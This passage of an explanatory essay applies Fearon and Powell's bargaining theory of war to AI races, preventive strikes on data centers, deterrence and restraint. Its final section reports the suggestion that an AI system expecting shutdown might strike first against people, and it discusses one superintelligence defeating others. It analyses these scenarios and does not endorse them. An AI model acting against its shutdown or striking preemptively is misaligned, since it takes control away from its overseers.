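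How large the jump must be again depends on bargaining power. Powell shows that any jump can lead patient states to war if the state gaining territory makes the demands. If the other state makes them, the jump must exceed d/(1 − d), the same threshold as in his model of preventive war. With d = 0.2, control of the pass would have to raise A's chance of winning by more than 0.25. Powell considers such large jumps less plausible than small ones.

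He also applies the idea, more loosely, to rival factions within a state. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. War would destroy a fifth of it, and each state has an even chance of winning. The faction ruling A keeps 90 percent of A's resources while in power and gets 10 percent when out of power. It has a 40 percent chance of staying in power under peace, but a 90 percent chance after a victory. Its expected payoff is 0.33 from war and only 0.42 of whatever A gets from peace, so it would need a settlement worth at least 0.78 to A. B will concede no more than 0.6. Both factions would be better off if the opposition could promise the rulers a generous share after taking power, but it cannot commit to this.

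### How large must the shift be?

Powell acknowledges that the shift his condition requires may seem implausibly large. A declining state can often offset part of its decline by spending more on arms, but models that assume states cannot affect shifts in power leave this out.

But the condition is sufficient for war, not necessary. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in the next period and to 0.8 in the one after. With d = 0.2, each shift of 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.25. But B expects 0.48 from fighting at the start, and will have only 0.36 once both shifts are complete. Even if A gives B the whole prize in the first two periods, this doesn't make up for the later loss if δ is above about 0.9. Waiting until the second period to fight would be worth only 0.32 to B. So B attacks at once, although neither shift would lead to war by itself.

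Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, proves a more general result for shifts in power that continue over any number of periods. His condition implies war in more cases than earlier ones did, including when power shifts relatively slowly but persistently. This makes the theory easier to apply to long-term economic growth, which rarely changes military odds by 25 percentage points in a year.

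Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. For example, let A's chance of winning be 0.40 this year, 0.41 next year and 0.81 from then on, with δ = 0.95 and d = 0.2. B averages 0.48 per year if it attacks immediately, but it can average about 0.49 if it takes a large share of the territory this year and attacks next year, before its chance of winning falls to 0.19.

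Gradual change can therefore lead to war when A's economy is growing, but not when A gains strength by taking territory in small slices. A can keep B from fighting by taking smaller slices, but it usually has no comparable way to slow its economic growth.

### How fighting can end a commitment problem

A state that fights because it cannot trust its opponent's promises has no obvious reason to trust a peace treaty later. In most models of commitment problems the loser disappears, so the question doesn't arise. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, point out that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. They argue that a theory of war is incomplete unless it explains how fighting removes the cause of the war.

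Their answer is that fighting destroys what the states could win by breaking the peace. In their model, a war is a series of battles, and the states can negotiate before each one. A state that attacks while its opponent is holding back gains a temporary advantage. Peace is stable only if both states can credibly threaten to punish such an attack with enough further fighting. But each knows that the other will want to settle at the next opportunity, which weakens the threat.

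In one example, each side starts with 30 units of resources, and they dispute a prize worth 12. Every battle uses up one unit of each side's resources and has an 18 percent chance of ending in one side's collapse, in which case the other takes everything left. If neither side collapses, they fight 12 battles and then make peace. Before the twelfth battle, 50 units remain, counting the prize, so an even split gives each side 25. A surprise attack is worth 28.3, because the attacker may win everything and otherwise expects a peace worth 24 right afterward. After that battle, 48 units remain and an even split is worth 24. A surprise attack is now worth slightly less than that, because it would lead to six more battles before the next chance to settle. By then the two sides have used up 24 units fighting over a prize worth 12.

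This shows that states with complete information can fight and then negotiate, which Gartzke had doubted. But the chance of fighting 12 such battles without a collapse is only about 9 percent, so the example does not reproduce the large share of wars that end in settlements. The example also concerns first-strike advantages. Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect the result to have broader implications, but exhausting both sides may not stop one from growing faster afterward.

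### Evidence

Researchers can rarely separate the effects of commitment problems and private information in historical wars, so Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used laboratory experiments to isolate each. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent, while private information had no significant effect when power was shifting. These results support Powell's emphasis on commitment, but they don't rule out an effect of private information when power is stable, and laboratory participants risk far less than governments do.

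The best statistical evidence that Powell cites comes from American state politics. A party that expects to lose control of the legislature can protect its policies by giving the governor a veto over individual spending items, or by making agencies follow procedures that slow later changes. Studies by Rui de Figueiredo and a colleague found that parties do this. Under majority rule, a few seats can transfer control of a legislature, but Powell notes that the sources of sudden shifts are much less clear where institutions are weak. For civil wars, he cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 cases chosen at random from 139, which found that wars tended to end when foreign support for one side changed, usually for reasons unrelated to the fighting. Powell leaves open how important shifting power is as a cause of conflict.

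### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell also describes a commitment problem that doesn't require a shift in power. Most bargaining models include the cost of fighting but not the cost of staying armed. Yet a state may have to pay for deterrence in every period. A successful war would eliminate the threat and let the state spend that money on something else.

Suppose A and B each have half of all resources, and each spends 0.15 on arms to deter the other. Peace leaves each with 0.35 to consume in every period. If war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so patient states prefer to fight. If each spent only 0.05 on arms, peace would be worth 0.45 and they would prefer peace. In general, at least one patient state prefers war if war destroys a smaller share of resources than the two states together spend on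 arms. An advantage for the attacker makes war attractive even when military spending is lower. Both states would gain from agreeing to disarm, but neither could be sure that the other would not rearm and attack.

President Eisenhower considered this problem in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of maintaining a deterrent indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." He thought the United States would then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favorable moment. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but worried about paying for it forever.

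## Why AI strategists cite Fearon and Powell

Powell's condition for war requires a large, rapid shift in the odds of victory, which few ordinary changes produce. Some researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence could produce one. AGI would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of them. A state that built such systems well before its rivals might use them to invent new weapons or disable its rivals' computer networks. At the extreme, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all rivals and keep that position.

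In the bargaining model, the state close to AGI is A, and its rival is B. A would rather promise B a share of the benefits than be attacked, and B would rather have that share than fight. But if A gains a decisive advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking its promise. B therefore has a reason to attack while it still can, even if A never intends to start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell for the point that a shift in power can make bargaining fail even when both sides have complete information.

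### The argument for expecting conflict

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a world in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They consider sabotage relatively easy, so the threat of it could deter states from making such a bid.

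If the threat of sabotage works, nobody has to carry it out. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford describes a settlement that might follow, in which the United States and China agree to develop AI more slowly to preserve a balance of power. This resembles compensation in classical balance-of-power politics. A government can hardly stop its economy from growing, but it can decide not to build a more powerful AI system.

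B would still have to check that A was keeping the agreement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether states would accept the monitoring this requires. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Advocates of racing to superintelligence face a related difficulty. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the United States has a reason to race only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions are true, China has a reason to stop the United States by force.

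In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a game between the two countries. In the simplest version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers such as misuse, the spread of AI to other actors, and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

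AI could also make war more likely through private information. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's 1995 article when they argue that two states might go to war, each expecting to win. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. One state might also have secretly penetrated the other's military networks. It could prove this only by revealing how it got in, and the other would then close the gap. Similarly, Japan could not reveal its war plan in 1904 without helping Russia counter it.

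Spying may reduce this uncertainty. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China will follow American AI development closely and that American projects probably won't be secure enough to prevent it. But it adds that China might be slow to take alarm, because influential people there seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Better information would not necessarily make war less likely. If A really is about to gain a decisive advantage, B may be less likely to attack while it doesn't know.

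### Fearon on AGI and nuclear weapons

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear states this much. Until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle, and no defense can reliably stop it. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7 percent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not enable a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

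He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as its strength.

AGI could end this situation by allowing a state to destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to build a nearly perfect defense. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The target could also add decoys and keep its control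 systems off any network the attacker could reach.

Even a perfect missile defense might not eliminate a rival's nuclear deterrent, because a nuclear weapon doesn't have to arrive by missile. A state worried about losing its deterrent could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory or put them in underwater vehicles near the rival's ports. Fearon imagines someone replying that AGI would detect all the smuggling too, and answers, "That would really be something." He argues that if we can credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow, we can invent endless threats with no possible defense, which leaves little to discuss about policy.

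Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to assume Fearon's list of countermeasures is complete. But it gives B no way to estimate how likely such a defeat is, which B needs to know to decide whether attacking is worth it.

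Fearon also does not predict peace. He accepts that AGI might help a state seize less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If AGI made nuclear forces less secure for a time, states would probably build more weapons or change how they control them, which would also be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but worries somewhat more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He worries most that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction and spread distrust within societies.

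### What the dispute turns on

Powell's model shows which of these disagreements matter for preventive war. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A and B are nuclear states, each has an even chance of winning a war today (p = 0.5), and war would destroy 90 percent of what is at stake (d = 0.9). War is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to each.

If war stays this destructive, no shift in the odds can meet Powell's condition. The shift Δ would have to exceed d/(1 − d), which is 9, but A's chance of winning can rise by at most 0.5. B will attack now only if it expects to keep less than 0.05 later, and it can expect more than that because it has to concede only what A could get by fighting and keeps everything that peace saves.

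| After the shift in power | What A could secure by force | What B keeps in peace | B's choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, war destroys 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 | Wait |
| A certain to win, war destroys 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | Wait |
| A certain to win, war destroys 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | Wait |
| A certain to win, war destroys nothing | 1.00 | 0 | Attack |

In the last case, B gets 0.05 by fighting now and nothing by waiting, so it fights if it is patient. (With δ below 0.95, B would rather take the whole prize for one period and lose everything afterward.) AI therefore causes war in this example only if it makes A's later victory both nearly certain and nearly free of damage. If war would still destroy more than 5 percent of the prize, B would rather wait. Fearon's argument about smuggled bombs and hidden submarines implies that B will always be able to do at least that much damage.

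As in the earlier examples, the result depends on who makes the demands. If A made them and was certain to win later, B would be left with nothing, so B would attack now even if war remained just as destructive. Fearon's comparison with an auction suggests that A could not push B this far, because B could threaten nuclear war over such a demand.

In the model, destruction is also no worse for B than subjugation. B gets zero if defeated, whether A occupies its cities peacefully or burns them. If B counts the deaths in a nuclear war as a further loss of 0.1, fighting now is worth −0.05, and B would rather submit. Some governments might instead judge subjugation to be worse than destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red," and fear that officials in an AI race will accept a large risk of catastrophe to avoid losing to a rival.

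B also has to act on its beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike is impossible. Fearon's engineering arguments can prevent that attack only if leaders know and accept them.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyze three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. They cite Fearon's 1995 article, but their framework includes several factors that simple bargaining models omit.

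Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from the later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

- **The expected shift in power.** Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is fast and the first state to develop AGI keeps its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.
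- **How well an attack would work.** In Powell's model, war settles the dispute for good. A strike on data centers might only delay a rival.
- **What an attack would cost.** This includes the danger of escalation to a general war.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** The framework counts excessive demands by a stronger rival as well as armed attack, just as Fearon's declining state fears the peace it would have to accept.

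The finding about monopolies makes sense because a state that already has AGI is the declining state, B, which will lose its advantage when others catch up. Suppose AI gives it a 90 percent chance of winning now in a war that destroys a tenth of the prize. Attacking is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the prize, while it might expect only half after its rival catches up. A state without AGI has much less to gain from attacking a nuclear rival, only 0.05 in the earlier example.

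A limited strike changes the calculation because it may not lead to a full war. Suppose B expects an even split to last unless AI gives A complete dominance, which would leave B with nothing. B would start a nuclear war worth 0.05 to it only if it thought the chance of dominance was above 90 percent. Now suppose B could instead stop A's project by bombing data centers, with a 20 percent risk of nuclear war. The strike would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41, and B would prefer it to waiting if it thought the chance of dominance was above 18 percent. If the strike worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 30 percent.

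This is a reason to make AI infrastructure harder to destroy. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack* recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers if AGI depends on very large computing facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience and ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

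This advice is in tension with MAIM, which relies on each state's ability to sabotage the other. Well-protected data centers make a strike less tempting, but they also make the threat of sabotage less effective against a state that really is trying to dominate. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends such threats as an effort to maintain a balance of power. Which approach is safer depends partly on whether threats can deter states from seeking dominance, or whether states will keep seeking it once they are better protected.

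Data centers are already military targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The attacks disrupted financial and other services. They show that data centers are vulnerable, but not that a state would attack a nuclear power to stop it from developing AGI.

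Some American analysts want the government to plan for that possibility. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a proposal by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to consider strikes on Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching AGI. Stokes spoke at an online event a week after CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which examines how AGI could affect competition between the two countries without judging whether or when it will arrive. He said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes, but he did not call for an attack now.

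Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may prepare for it better but may also be more willing to attack.

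### Can a leading state promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other nuclear powers that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Under this strategy, which they call restraint, the United States could keep powerful AI but would give up the option of using it to destroy or subjugate other countries. They argue that the United States would benefit too, because even a preventive war it could win would probably be extremely damaging.

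Their proposals address both of Fearon's main causes of war. If the United States has no wish to dominate others but they don't know this, it needs to convey its intentions. If it would be tempted to dominate them once it could, it has to change its future incentives or remove the option, because information alone is not enough.

Costly signals can provide some reassurance. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. But that damage would have to outweigh whatever even an aggressive government expected to gain from dominance. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the breach at all.

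Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. How a government behaves today is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and penalties that seem large today might become trivial. If AI made the economy many times larger, for instance, a government could easily afford to forfeit a sum that would be ruinous now.

They also describe a type shift problem. Standard models of signaling assume that a state's intentions stay the same, but new leaders take office and existing leaders change their minds. A rival might believe that the present American government is peaceful but expect overwhelming power to corrupt it, or the next government to be more aggressive. An honest signal of today's intentions would not remove that fear.

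A foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes dominating other countries very difficult or impossible. To the extent that it works, it avoids both problems, because rivals no longer have to rely on what a stronger United States would choose to do. In Powell's model, it reduces what A could later secure by force. The difficulty is finding an action that A cannot reverse using its new AI systems. Patell and Guest discuss measures available now, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave and using hardware to limit the capabilities of AI systems. They consider the mechanisms that might work best to be speculative, partly because some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

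They are more optimistic when rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the rival. Suppose B thinks each of these is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it. B then estimates the overall danger at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If signals of restraint reduce the last probability to 30 percent, that estimate falls to about 19 percent. In the earlier example, this would dissuade B from a strike that works half the time, but not quite from one that always works. Restraint may also only need to last until the rival catches up.

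### Conflict involving AI systems themselves

The theory can also describe conflict between people and AI systems that have their own goals. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people might try to shut down an AI system before it became too powerful to stop, while the system, expecting this, might act first. Both could prefer cooperation and still have a reason to strike. This combines Fearon's preventive war with his example of the gunslingers. Closely monitoring what AI systems can do would reduce private information, and limiting how fast their capabilities grow would reduce the shift in power. But an AI system may have no cities or territory, which makes it harder to see what the two sides could offer each other or how they could agree to limit the fighting. *The Polarity Problem* considers conflict among AI systems and compares a world in which one superintelligence defeats all others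 with a world in which many coordinate and compete. Bargaining theory is more relevant to the second, where peace would depend partly on whether AI systems can make commitments that states cannot.
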